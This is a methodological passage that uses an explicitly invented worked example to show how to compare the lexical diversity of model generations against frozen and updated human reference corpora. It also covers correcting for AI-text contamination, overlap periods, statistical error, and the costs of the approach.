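Suppose a team compares three generations of a model, released in 2024, 2025 and 2026, using a measure that scores each text separately, such as MTLD. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The team fixes a frozen reference of 2,000 human texts from 2021, half of them news articles and half personal essays. It cuts every text to its first 500 words. The average score is 100.
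2. At each release, it has the model write texts in the same genres and cuts them to the same length. It saves the output. The three generations score 84, 82 and 82.
3. Each year, it collects new human texts according to the same plan and removes those that a detector flags, but keeps an unscreened copy. These updated references score 98, 95 and 92.
4. The team overlaps the old and new references. Text from 2021 that it collects in the new way also scores 100, so the change of method has not shifted the baseline. In 2026 a source of essays closes and the team has to replace it. The 2025 reference scored 95 with the old source and would have scored 97 with the new one, so the team subtracts 2 points from the 2026 score of 94.
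5. It scores the saved human and model texts again whenever the software changes. If the 2021 texts now score 103 instead of 100, it recalculates every other score with the new version too.
6. It estimates how much AI text remains in each updated reference after screening.

The fourth step also has a precedent in climate science. Under the monitoring principles of the Global Climate Observing System, old and new observing systems should overlap for a suitable period, so that researchers do not mistake the effect of a new instrument for a change in the climate.

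| Model released | Model score | Frozen reference | Gap with frozen | Updated reference | Gap with updated | Difference between gaps | Remaining AI text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 98 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 82 | 100 | 18 | 95 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 82 | 100 | 18 | 92 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

With only the updated reference, the team would conclude that models were catching up with people, because the gap shrank from 14 points to 10. But measured against the frozen reference, the models lost 2 points of variety in 2025 and then stayed the same. The updated gap shrank because the human reference fell further, by 6 points.

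The two gaps differ by the same amount as the two references, which is 8 points in 2026. The team can use its estimate of contamination to split these 8 points by cause. If the remaining AI text scores 82, like the latest model, the human texts alone average (92 − 0.15 × 82) / 0.85, or 93.8. AI text then accounts for 1.8 of the 8 points and a change in human writing for the other 6.2. The latest model's gap with people writing now would be 11.8 points, between the gap of 10 with the updated reference and the gap of 18 with the frozen one.

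This division is only as accurate as the contamination estimate, so the team should also report how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the conclusion. AI text could account for all 8 points only if it made up 44 per cent of the updated reference, rather than the estimated 15.

The difference between the gaps is negative when the updated reference is more varied than the frozen one, as with the vocabulary of the CHI papers. Subtracting one gap from the other works for measures of spread, including mean pairwise cosine, though splitting the result into a part due to AI text and a part due to human change then requires the formula for pairs. Subtraction does not work for distances between collections, because a model could be 0.30 away from both references even if the two references were far apart. For these measures, the team has to measure the distance between the two references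 directly.

### Costs and limits

The main cost is collecting new human text every year. At $20 each, 1,000 supervised essays would cost $20,000 a year before staff time. An overlap requires two collections for the same period. The team also needs permission to keep the full texts, not just word counts.

The team has to save each model's output while the model is still available, because companies withdraw old models. Parikh reports that researchers can no longer measure some retired models through commercial services. The team should also keep part of the frozen reference unpublished to reduce the chance that later models train on it.

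Small differences may be due to chance. If each human reference has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4. The 2-point difference in 2024 would then be too small to interpret, while the 8-point difference in 2026 would be clear. Collecting more text reduces this error but not any bias in the choice of sources.

The 6.2 points that the team attributes to human writing could have several explanations, even if the result is precise. People may have picked up habits from chatbots, their writing may have been changing anyway, or different people may be writing, as on the Reddit forums. A projection from the years before 2022 could suggest how much change to expect without chatbots. The 6.2 points also depend on the detector, which may make more errors if people increasingly write like chatbots.

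If people begin writing in a format that did not exist in 2021, the frozen reference will have no examples of it. The team can compare models with current human examples but cannot calculate a frozen gap. Adding the format to the updated reference alone would change the mix of genres and could shift that reference's score even if people's other writing stayed the same. The team would have to report the new format separately until it had enough years of data to use an early collection as a frozen reference.
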